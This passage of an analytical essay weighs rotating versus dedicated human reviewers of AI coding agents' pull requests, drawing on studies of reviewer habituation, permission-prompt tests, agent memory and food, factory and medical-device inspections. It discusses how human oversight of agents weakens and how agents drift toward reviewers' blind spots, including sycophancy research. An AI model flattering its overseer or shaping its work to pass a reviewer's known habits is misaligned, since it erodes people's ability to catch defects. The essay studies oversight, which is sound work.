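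The risk of losing a dedicated reviewer is often given as a reason to rotate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reviewer will leave before the project ends, and a planned changeover takes 40 hours of learning. Even if the changeover removed the whole risk, it would save time on average only if the project would lose more than 400 hours (40 ÷ 0.1) to an unexpected departure, including the time a successor would need to learn the project. That is ten weeks of full-time work. A million-line project with no written history could lose that much, especially if agents kept submitting work that nobody could properly judge. A small, well-documented project would not, and written notes or a second informed reviewer would protect it with less effort.

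### Choosing reviewers so that knowledge spreads

Large teams face a similar choice with every pull request, and some use software to suggest a reviewer. A simple recommender suggests whoever has worked most on the changed files. That person's review is likely to be well informed, but the same few experts get most of the work, and nobody else learns the files.

*Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation* (Mirsaeedi and Rigby, 2020) compared reviewer recommenders by how much the chosen reviewers knew about the files, how much work fell on the core team, and how many files were at risk from people leaving. It simulated each recommender by replaying a project's past reviews, replacing the actual reviewers with the ones the recommender would have chosen, and working out who would then have known what.

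| Recommender | Reviewers' expertise | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the files' owners | not given | up to 65% more |
| Favours people who would learn and are likely to stay | 26% lower | 29% fewer |
| Sofia, which switches between experts and learners | 6% higher | 28% fewer |

Mirsaeedi and Rigby judged that always choosing reviewers who would learn from the review gave up too much expertise. Their recommender, Sofia, checks whether any file in the change is hoarded. If so, it suggests someone who would learn the file, and otherwise it suggests an expert. Sofia kept most of the reduction in risk, slightly raised reviewers' expertise compared with the projects' actual choices, and increased the core team's workload by only 0.09%.

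Sofia does well because it assigns newcomers only to code that few people know. Rotation on a fixed schedule brings in a newcomer whether or not anyone else already knows the code. A manager could apply Sofia's rule by hand and bring in someone new when only one person understands an important part of the project.

However, the simulation assumes that the learner would have learned the file by reviewing it, and it cannot show which defects the learner would have missed. An uninformed review is also most dangerous for a file that only one person knows, because few people could correct the mistake later. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* considers adding a learner to such reviews instead of replacing the expert, though this takes a second person's time.

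Live experiments could close the gap. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation Accuracy Latency Workload and Bystanders* (2026) describes three trials in which Meta randomised how it recommended reviewers, either for each change or for all of an author's changes during the trial. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, also reports live experiments at Meta, on changes that seemed likely to introduce defects. A company with enough agent projects could compare dedicated and rotating reviewers by randomly assigning each project to one arrangement or the other.

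### Ownership when an agent writes the code

If an agent makes every change, the older measure gives the agent 100% ownership and every human none. That figure is correct but useless, because an agent cannot answer for the code as a colleague can. Review ownership is still a useful measure, and a dedicated reviewer has all of it. This puts the reviewer in Carla's category, which was associated with fewer defects in Qt and OpenStack.

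That reviewer has less support than Carla did, though. With no human author to share the knowledge, the reviewer is the only person who knows each file from the first day, and nobody will know the files if the reviewer leaves. The argument for spreading knowledge is therefore stronger here than in the teams that Mirsaeedi and Rigby studied.

Reviewers may also know less than review records suggest. Thongtanunam and colleagues counted anyone who posted at least one comment on a change as its reviewer. Duma and colleagues found that many human comments on agents' pull requests only tell the agent what to do next. Someone who writes "rebase" on 100 pull requests would look like a strong owner without having understood any of them. A better check is to ask the reviewer to explain part of the design without the agent's help.

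The argument against having many contributors applies less well to reviewers. Bird and colleagues were worried about programmers who misunderstood one another while writing parts of the same system. Successive reviewers of one agent's work don't write the code, so they can't cause that problem directly, but they can cause a related one by giving the agent conflicting instructions. For example, one reviewer might ask for small, repetitive functions and the next might ask for them all to be merged. None of the ownership studies measured this.

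Some of the knowledge that a human team loses is also easier to keep in an agent project. Instructions to an agent are usually text, and the project can save them along with the agent's plans and the discussion of each pull request. The agent can search those records and explain the code to a new reviewer at any time. It can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, such as the privacy objection in the call.

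Rotation leaves former reviewers who know part of the project, and if they stay in the organisation, one of them could step in when the current reviewer leaves. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly when agents write the code. At the pace of GitHub's port to Rust, a reviewer who had handed over ten weeks earlier would have missed nearly 90 pull requests.

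## How repeated review changes the reviewer and the agent

Someone who keeps reviewing an agent's work learns the project, but may start to read less carefully. The agent can change too, because a reviewer's corrections end up in its instructions and memory. Either change can raise the share of work that passes review without the work getting better.

### Rising approval among repeat reviewers

The most direct evidence about reviewers comes from *Habituation at the Gate*, in which Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars. The reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews, a median of 17 each. Most of the pull requests they reviewed came from Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

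A review in this data approves the change, requests changes or only comments. The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and compared the early half with the late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. They also cut each person's sequence into tenths and pooled everyone's first tenth, second tenth and so on, which shows a wider gap:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
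|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The paper also gives change-request rates of 11.2% for the early half and 5.6% for the late half. This looks like a mistake, because averaging the tenths in each half gives about 8.9% and 6.7%.

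Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved a larger share in their late half, 28% approved a smaller share and 20% did not change. The average shift was about a quarter of its standard deviation across reviewers, which statisticians usually call a small effect. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew much more, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

The approval rates look low because they are calculated per review, and one pull request can have several reviews. A pull request that needs two rounds of comments before approval has one approval in three reviews, while one that needs a single round has one in two. The rate can therefore rise because agents need fewer corrections, even if the reviewer's standards stay the same.

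### What the checks rule out

Developers updated these agents during 2025, so later pull requests may have been better. To separate the effect of experience from that of the date, Yu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each of the 343 reviewers whose decisions varied. This method estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each factor. Approval rose with the number of earlier reviews for 65% of these reviewers. It rose with the date for 46%, which is close to what chance would produce. This favours experience as the explanation, but a reviewer's experience and the date always rise together, and 17 reviews are not many for separating their effects.

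The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat over the seven months, so reviewers were not just getting smaller changes. But size is a poor measure of difficulty and does not measure correctness.

The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and people's work in 37.8%. By June the rate for people's work was 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. That rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same pattern. The decline for people's work is also uncertain, because *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, describes that rate as having no clear direction.

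### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for why reviewers approved more of the agents' work. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the work was usually sound, in which case approving more of it was justified. They may have approved work to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated and looked less carefully.

The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate held steady wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that if justified trust were the only cause, people would have approved more but inspected just as deeply.

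This argument is weaker than it looks, because approvals usually need fewer comments than refusals. If approvals carried 0.2 inline comments on average and all other reviews carried 1.32, the rise in approvals shown in the table would by itself cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.85. That would account for about three-quarters of the observed fall, even if reviewers handled each kind of review as before. Comments are also a loose measure of scrutiny. Duma and colleagues found that many of them only steer the agent, so an agent that needs less steering will get fewer comments.

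*Beyond Lexical Metrics* further weakens the case for habituation. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and the share with a question, a suggested action or a block of code fell only from 73% to 71%. Vocabulary and technical detail also showed no steady decline. If reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments might have become shorter or vaguer.

Yu, Liu and Zhang found that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones, but not in the same direction for everyone. They suggest using these differences to monitor habituation. Their classifier for spotting late-period comments scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines false positives and misses, but labelling every comment "late" would have scored 0.71. The differences may also reflect the subjects of the later pull requests. Such a tool is therefore not a reliable way for a manager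 to decide whom to replace.

The evidence for workload is weak too. Waiting times more than tripled, but reviews submitted longer after a pull request opened were not significantly more likely to be approvals. Waiting time is also a poor measure of reading time, because it includes hours when the reviewer was asleep or the agent was revising its work.

Learning could also explain some of the rise. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments improved until about their fifth review of a file. The 400 repeat reviewers had a median of only 17 reviews of agents' work, so much of this learning may have happened in the first half of their reviews. As they learned, reviewers would ask fewer basic questions and raise fewer false alarms, so they would comment less without their comments getting worse, which fits the follow-up's results. Long-standing maintainers would have had less to learn about the code, but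 they still had to get used to the agents. If learning explains much of the rise, a team that replaces reviewers when their approval rate rises will remove them just as they become good at the job.

Neither paper measured code quality, so this evidence can't settle why approval rose. If approval was the right decision in 28% of reviews at the start and 42% at the end, a perfectly consistent reviewer would have produced the same rise. The data also stop in July 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then, so a higher approval rate is easier to justify now. The rise is well established for these reviewers, and habituation is a plausible cause of some of it, but nobody knows how much.

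### Detection when the right answer is known

To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers need a case where approval is plainly wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that used one. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

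Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. Here the detection probability itself fell, even though the danger was just as real after 50 prompts. This is much stronger evidence of habituation than anything in the GitHub data, although ordinary tiredness could have the same effect.

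The result may not transfer to a project reviewer. The testers were not protecting their own code, and the decline happened within one session, not over weeks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which gave it a reason to publicise how badly people do.

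In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of attention. Still, people who routinely approve commands evidently stop to consider plans. A project may be able to keep a reviewer attentive, without replacing them, by asking for fewer and larger decisions.

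### How experienced users supervise an agent

Experience does not simply make people withdraw. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

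Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). This kind of active supervision depends on the knowledge a long-serving reviewer has.

Some of the increase may only reflect a change in how users stop the agent. Users who approve each step can refuse a prompt, but those who have turned prompts off have to interrupt. At the time, Claude Code also started new users on manual approval, so they had to change a setting before they could supervise it any other way. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

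Another weakness of the comparison is that it groups people by how much they have used the product. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably left long before reaching that number. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reviewer with their own earlier reviews.

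Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Much of the reduced supervision seems justified, at least for these users, although Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded.

Data from outside the company also show people delegating more without intervening less. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. Users interrupted Claude Code at a steady rate over time, in 3.5–5.2% of turns. They objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent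 wrote nearly all the code. The study did not sort users by experience, so an increase among some could hide a decline among others.

People report the same willingness to delegate. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed a non-representative sample, mostly from Germany, and 68% of the coding agent users in it agreed that they hand over more work as they gain experience. Trust can also fall with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students whose trust in a coding assistant had risen at first. After a longer project, 48.6% of them trusted it more and 40.0% trusted it less.

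A reviewer's own history is a better guide than a general rule about experience. A rising approval rate alone does not distinguish a reviewer who still finds serious problems from one who has stopped finding them.

### Whether a new project restores attention

Rotation can fix habituation only if the new reviewer brings fresh attention. Someone who has never reviewed an agent's work presumably does. But many teams would rotate people among projects that all use agents, and then whether rotation helps depends on what the reviewer has got used to.

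If reviewers get used to a particular project, moving them to another should restore their attention. If they get used to one agent's style, they need a different agent. If they get used to agents' work in general, neither change helps much, and a reviewer may be just as inattentive on a new project while also not knowing the code.

Yu and colleagues' results slightly favor the last possibility. Among people who had reviewed at least two agents, approval rose by 9.8 percentage points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. The researchers interpret these similar increases as a sign that the reviewers changed, rather than that one agent improved. But the figures come from only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent, and just one or two allowed a direct comparison of the same person across agents, so the averages mostly describe different people. For Cursor, approval fell by 10.3 points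 across ten combinations.

The shifts also differed more between agents among all repeat reviewers, with rises of 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and a fall of 1.4 for Cursor. The margins of error are wide enough that the true shifts could still be similar. The analysis also doesn't separate a person's reviews by project.

Research on security warnings gives a reason to expect some carry-over. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people saw frequent notifications unrelated to security, then a single security warning. People who had grown used to the notifications paid less attention to the warning and obeyed it less, although they had never seen it before. The effect was stronger when the notifications and the warning looked and felt alike, and the researchers attribute it to habituation, not fatigue. A later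 article, also titled *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field, in which giving warnings a different appearance or a different way of responding reduced the carry-over.

The comparison is loose, because dismissing a notification takes a second and reviewing a pull request can take an hour. But pull requests on GitHub look much the same in every project, with the same layout, green ticks and approval button. When one agent writes them all, the descriptions read alike too. Based on the warning experiments, changing how the reviewer has to respond might do more than moving the reviewer to another project. For example, reviewers could have to write down the most likely way a change could fail before approving it. Nobody has tested this on agent projects.

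Another argument against swapping reviewers as a cure is that it does not reduce anyone's exposure to agents' work. Suppose four reviewers each look after one agent project, and each project produces ten pull requests a week. After 12 weeks, each reviewer has read 120 agent pull requests, the same number as if they had swapped projects every three weeks. If a project takes 40 hours to learn, swapping also raises the team's total learning time from 160 hours to 640. Swapping does give each project four reviewers over the 12 weeks, which may be worth the extra time.

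Adding four more reviewers would reduce it to 60 pull requests each, which is nearer to what Yu and colleagues recommend. They propose a rotation policy that stops one person from accumulating too large a share of agent reviews, a second look at long runs of approvals, and a display that shows reviewers their own approval trend beside later defects. They tested none of these. A more useful study would follow people who move between projects that use the same agent, and plant known defects before and after the move. Rotation among projects works if detection recovers after the move. If detection stays low or falls, the changeovers leave the team with uninformed reviewers and no improvement in detection.

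### How an agent comes to fit its reviewer

Agents can adapt to a reviewer in several ways. The most immediate is through the conversation, because earlier corrections stay in the text the model reads before its next answer. Instruction files last longer. If a reviewer writes "keep functions short" in a file the agent reads at the start of every task, the preference applies until someone removes it.

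Memory systems do something similar without anyone writing the rule. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes them as extracting short notes from past conversations, retrieving the ones that seem relevant to a new task, and adding them to the model's input. Suppose a reviewer rejects three outside libraries because each was too large for the job, and the system stores a note that the reviewer prefers code without outside libraries. Two months later the project needs encryption, and the agent writes its own instead of using a well-tested library. The reviewer sees the familiar style and approves the code.

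Much of this adaptation is useful to a project. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) presents a coding agent that builds its memory from a project's past changes and then adds solutions that people have validated, so that it gradually follows the project's conventions. But if a reviewer approves a solution without noticing a defect, the agent can store that defect as an example to copy. With a dedicated reviewer, the same blind spot affects every entry.

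Researchers usually study the harmful side of this under the name sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Early work looked at single conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers when a user asked, "Are you sure?" (described in Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). More recently, researchers have studied whether a longer history with the user makes sycophancy worse.

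Jain and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models these histories, or short profiles drawn from them, and asked for advice on personal disputes. Another model judged whether each answer attributed any fault to the user. With a stored profile, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that the problem is not inevitable. These models are now old, and the study tested personal advice, not code.

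Two tests are closer to the encryption example. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers cases where a user's stored belief, preference or decision influences a new task that calls for facts or updated information. *PersistBench* (2026) gives models memories that contain clearly false or extreme views and then asks objective questions. One category tests whether models defer to a user whom the memory describes as an expert, even when that user's earlier opinion was wrong. This failure is relevant to dedicated reviewers because they are the project's recognised experts. But the test's designers chose the false memories to provoke the failure, so the results don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary work.

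In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) measured how much fitting a coding agent to one person changes its work. They used 206 recorded sessions by 13 developers to produce a written summary of each developer's preferences, then gave it to an agent for tasks the agent had not seen. One model played the developer, and another scored out of 100 how well the agent completed the task.

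| Guidance given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| The developer's own preferences | 67.6 |
| Another developer's preferences | 67.8 |
| Guidance pooled from all developers | 68.4 |

Another developer's preferences helped as much as the developer's own, so most of the benefit seems to come from advice that would suit anyone. The exception was 12 tasks for which the developer had at least six related past sessions. On those tasks, the developer's own preferences beat no guidance by 10.2 points and beat another developer's preferences by 8.9 points.

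A months-long agent project with one reviewer and many related tasks resembles those 12 tasks more than the rest. But 12 is a very small number, and the advantage may come from project knowledge that got into the summary, even though Huang and colleagues tried to keep task details out. The scores also measure whether the agent did what the developer asked for, not whether it began to repeat the developer's mistakes.

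Training is the slowest way for review to change the agent. A model trained on people's ratings becomes more likely to produce whatever people rate highly, including work that only looks correct to someone who can't check it. One reviewer's approvals on one project would not normally change the underlying model, but they would if the company fine-tuned its agent on the pull requests that reviewer had accepted. The resulting habits would be harder to find and remove than a note in a file.

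Nobody has measured whether an agent drifts toward its reviewer's preferences over a long project, or whether such drift causes the reviewer to miss more defects. The studies above establish separate parts of the process, mostly in short tests and often outside programming.

If an agent does adapt to what its reviewer notices, the effect will be hard to tell from habituation. A reviewer might always notice poor names and never notice timing errors. Once the agent learns to choose good names, the reviewer's comments might drop from three per pull request to one. Approvals would rise and timing errors would still get through, even though the reviewer was reading as carefully as ever.

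Replacing this reviewer would help only if the new one looks for timing errors, and the agent would still have its notes for pleasing the old one. Because those notes are written down, the new reviewer can at least read and question them, which is impossible with the habits of a person who has left. Deleting them all would be simpler but wasteful, because the same file may contain both an unexamined dislike of outside libraries and the only record of why the site must not store customers' private pages. Someone therefore has to go through it line by line.

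## What happens when the same inspector returns

When a reviewer approves more of an agent's work over time, nobody rechecks that work to see what a fresh reviewer would have found. Government inspections come closer to offering this check. Inspectors visit the same kitchen or factory repeatedly and apply the same rules. Sometimes a new inspector takes over, often because a colleague has retired rather than because the site has changed. If the new inspector reports many more violations than the previous one did, then fewer on the next visit, the condition of the site probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

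### Restaurants in Florida

The most detailed study, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), covers 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors arrived unannounced with a printed list of 55 items, from food temperatures to self-closing toilet doors. State rules called for two or three inspections a year, but staff shortages usually kept the average below two.

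In just over a quarter of the inspections, the inspector had never visited the restaurant before. Inspectors on their first visit reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. The gap was widest for critical violations such as vermin or faulty wiring, at 37%. Over a restaurant's history, the number of reported violations jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops on that inspector's second visit and stays low until the next new inspector.

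Jin and Lee found little sign that the department caused this pattern by sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants. Inspectors mostly worked in a few postal districts near their homes, and a restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was slightly less likely to get a new inspector. Each critical violation made a new inspector more likely, but only by 0.2 percentage points.

They also tested the idea with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the changes of inspector predicted by some outside event. The events they chose were retirements and hirings in the same area during the previous quarter, since no single restaurant can cause an inspector to retire. Without personnel records, they treated an inspector's first appearance in the data as a hiring and the last as a retirement. The estimated jump in critical violations hardly changed. The estimate for non-critical violations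 nearly tripled, which suggests that staff turnover also affected those counts in some other way. Still, selection of dirty restaurants clearly does not account for the gap.

Corruption is also a poor explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine. The average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the department set the amount. A restaurant therefore had little to gain from winning over its inspector, and one that wanted to try had good reason to start on the first visit.

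### Falling attention or a restaurant that has adapted

A restaurant can learn what its inspector cares about. If the inspector is strict about toilets and relaxed about food temperatures, the manager will scrub the toilets and neglect the fridge, and a new inspector with other priorities will find many problems. The restaurant then resembles an agent that has learned its reviewer's preferences. A new inspector might instead find more problems because inspectors check everything on their first visit and later look mainly where they found problems before.

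Jin and Lee had enough data to try to separate these effects, which nobody has managed to do on an agent project. They estimated how strict each inspector was in each of three categories of violation, using all the restaurants that person had visited. If restaurants adapt to their inspector, the jump should depend on who came before, because a much stricter newcomer will find a kitchen prepared for someone more lenient. If inspectors' attention falls, the jump should appear whoever came before.

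The previous inspector's strictness mattered very little. When a new inspector was 65% stricter than the predecessor, the mismatch added only 1.9% to critical violations. It made no difference to violations in the middle category, which the state calls risk factors, and slightly reduced non-critical violations.

After this adjustment, new inspectors still reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than a returning inspector on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this 13–18% difference to attention, which would explain 48–67% of the raw gap.

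Their three categories are broad, though. A restaurant might learn that its inspector always checks the chopping boards and never the walls, which belong to the same category. When they repeated the analysis on four single items, the jump appeared in all four, ranging from 3.8% for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food to 16.7% for food labelling. They conclude that adaptation within categories plays only a small part, but the 3.8% figure means it could play a larger part in some cases.

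Jin and Lee also take no position on why attention falls. Inspectors who skip the corners that were clean last time may be using their time sensibly, which would not strictly be habituation. But whatever their reason, they miss problems that a colleague who checks those corners finds.

Most inspectors who were new to a restaurant were experienced. At the average inspection, the inspector had already done 1,535 others, and novices with 30 or fewer behind them carried out only about 1% of inspections. Moving experienced inspectors to an unfamiliar site was evidently enough to make them look more closely again. This is encouraging for a team that wants to rotate reviewers among agent projects, because the evidence from agent review left it unclear whether this would help. However, some of the decline persisted when inspectors changed restaurants. Novices reported 18–27% more violations than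 their colleagues, and counts fell by almost 4% with each earlier inspection the inspector had done that day.

### The drop after the first visit

Almost all of the decline comes on the new inspector's second visit. For a restaurant whose previous inspector visited four times, the regression predicts that a new inspector will report 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, or 17.8% of the average count. The predicted fall between the second and third visits is only 0.013, or 0.8% of the average.

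The second figure may be too low, because Jin and Lee fitted a straight line through inspectors' whole terms, some of which lasted 38 visits. When they included only restaurants whose last inspector had visited no more than three times, each extra visit was associated with about 0.07 fewer critical violations, or roughly 4.5% of the overall average. Most of the loss still occurs at the first return, which affects how long a term should be.

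In Florida, the big difference was between inspectors seeing a place for the first time and those who had seen it once before. That does not look much like growing boredom. The changes were more gradual in the other cases, where approval of agents' work on GitHub crept up over many reviews and the people who tested Claude Code's permission prompts got worse over dozens of prompts.

Violations can also fall steeply and then level off when nobody's attention has changed. Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, examined 549,398 inspections of American factories by OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety. Violations fell by 28–48% between a plant's first and second inspections, then declined much more slowly. The study counted all inspections of a plant, whether or not the same inspector returned, so much of the drop may have come from plants correcting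 what the first inspection found.

Restaurants also correct violations, so the drop in reported violations on an inspector's second visit is weak evidence of inattention. The rise when a new inspector takes over is much better evidence, because a cleaner kitchen would give the new inspector less to find. When the previous inspector had visited only once, the new one reported about 0.28 more critical violations than the previous one would have reported on returning. When the previous inspector had visited three times, the difference was 0.31.

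### Who inspects matters more than rotation

Jin and Lee used their estimates to simulate alternatives. In one, the department assigned inspectors at random within each district, which raised the share of first visits from 27% to over 80%. In the others, inspectors kept their restaurants but all inspected exactly like the average inspector or the strictest one.

| Violations reported per inspection | Actual | Random assignment | All like the average inspector | All like the strictest inspector |
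|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.62 | 1.90 | 1.49 | 5.02 |
| Risk factor | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 8.81 |
| Non-critical | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 9.38 |

Assigning inspectors at random increased detected critical violations by 17.6% and non-critical ones by 11.3%, mostly because inspectors looked more closely on first visits. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one had an effect 12 to 17 times as large.

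The simulation leaves out travel. Inspectors who worked near home would have to drive all over their district, and they would have time for fewer inspections unless the state hired more people.

The strictest inspector is not a realistic target. Some of that person's extreme score may be noise, since only 22 inspectors differed reliably from the comparison inspector on critical violations. A very strict inspector may also write up marginal faults that harm nobody. Bringing everyone to the average would have lowered the count of critical violations by 8%, so consistency alone has little value. The simulation is more useful as a measure of how widely inspectors differ than as a forecast of what training could do.

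Inspectors differ widely elsewhere too. In California, some inspectors had no violations in 17% of their workplace inspections, while others had none in 61%, according to *Study confirms safety inspections vary by inspector*, Safety News Alert's summary of research by the think tank RAND. Some of that range may be due to differences in the workplaces they visited.

A randomised trial of food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county, described in *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017), removes that doubt. The health department randomly assigned half of its inspectors to more than four months of joint visits. Two inspectors went to a restaurant together, judged it separately and then discussed where they differed. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they saw identical conditions. The department used the disagreements to write guidance and run weekly training sessions.

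Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that people in the two halves had carried out alone. Those who had taken part detected 17–19% more violations, and their results seemed to vary less between inspectors. This is about the gain Jin and Lee expected for critical violations if most restaurants got a new inspector at each visit. The gain Ho found came from people comparing their judgement with a colleague's, and did not require repeatedly moving them to unfamiliar sites.

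The differences between inspectors make it risky to change reviewers on an agent project. If the new reviewer is weaker than the old one, the project can easily lose more than it gains from fresh attention. Rotation does limit the damage from a bad choice, because no project has to keep its weakest reviewer from start to finish.

### Medical device plants and later recalls

A low count of violations may reflect a better site or a worse inspection, and the count alone can't fully distinguish the two. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, avoided this problem by looking at later product recalls. They matched 4,767 inspections of medical device plants with 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspected these plants every two years, and its investigators concluded that a plant needed official action,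 voluntary action or none.

On an investigator's first visit to a plant, a good result predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one, according to *UI study* (2017), the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering's report on the research. If the investigator had been there before, the result did not predict recalls at all. This could matter more than a few missed violations, because people rely on inspection results to decide which plants to worry about.

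The researchers also estimated the recall hazard, which is the chance of a recall at a given moment. It rose with the investigator's visits to the plant, whatever result the investigator gave:

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections | Recall hazard compared with the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |

The rise at the third visit is based on only 171 inspections, fewer than 4% of the total, and comes from an analysis the researchers added after their main one. Far more data supports the 21% figure. According to Siemsen, a plant's managers relax their standards once they know the investigator, so here too the inspected party may be adapting.

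Investigators were not assigned to plants at random. Ball and colleagues found no sign that a plant's recent recalls or last inspection result affected how familiar its investigator was. But familiar investigators were more common at plants whose products needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval. The researchers controlled for this, though perhaps not for everything that makes such products riskier. The estimate barely changed when they compared each visit only with other visits by the same investigator, so weaker investigators returning more often does not fully explain the result.

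Whether a colleague inspected the plant between an investigator's visits also seems to matter. In 73% of the repeat visits, the same investigator had made the previous inspection, and these back-to-back returns were associated with a higher hazard. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between, and the hazard was about 40% lower for each such return. An effect that large from so few visits is somewhat suspect, but it hints that a break can help a reviewer who already knows the site.

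According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That looks optimistic, because if every visit carried the same underlying risk, removing the extra 21% from second visits and 57% from all later ones would cut recalls by only about 8%. Reaching 20% would require repeat visits to be concentrated at plants with many recalls, or the latest visits to be much riskier than the 57% implies. If familiarity is the cause, even an 8% cut would cost the FDA only about $20,000 per recall prevented.

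### Factory audits for global brands

A smaller effect appears in private audits of suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company employed all the auditors, who checked for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations for the brands that bought from the factories. The company chose auditors mainly by language and availability, so a factory's record was unlikely to affect whether a familiar auditor returned.

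Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of 6.5. The difference may be small partly because most audits had at least two auditors, and a team with one returning member and two members new to the factory still counted as familiar.

Here, too, who the auditors were mattered at least as much as whether they had been there before. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. Mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

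The factories' own progress had a bigger effect than any of these. Auditors found 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth, after the researchers adjusted for returning auditors. Anyone who ignored this progress would have wrongly attributed much of the drop to auditors' familiarity with the factory.

Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors. But several managers at auditing firms told them that sending the same auditor back could make an audit faster and cheaper, because that person already knew the factory and its staff. None of the inspection studies quantifies this saving.

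### From inspections to agent projects

The main drawback of rotation in these studies is travel. Inspectors already know the rules and need little context to apply them. In Florida, the previous inspector's report was mostly yes-or-no marks against the 55 printed items and didn't describe the kitchen's layout, yet inspectors new to a kitchen still found more violations than returning ones.

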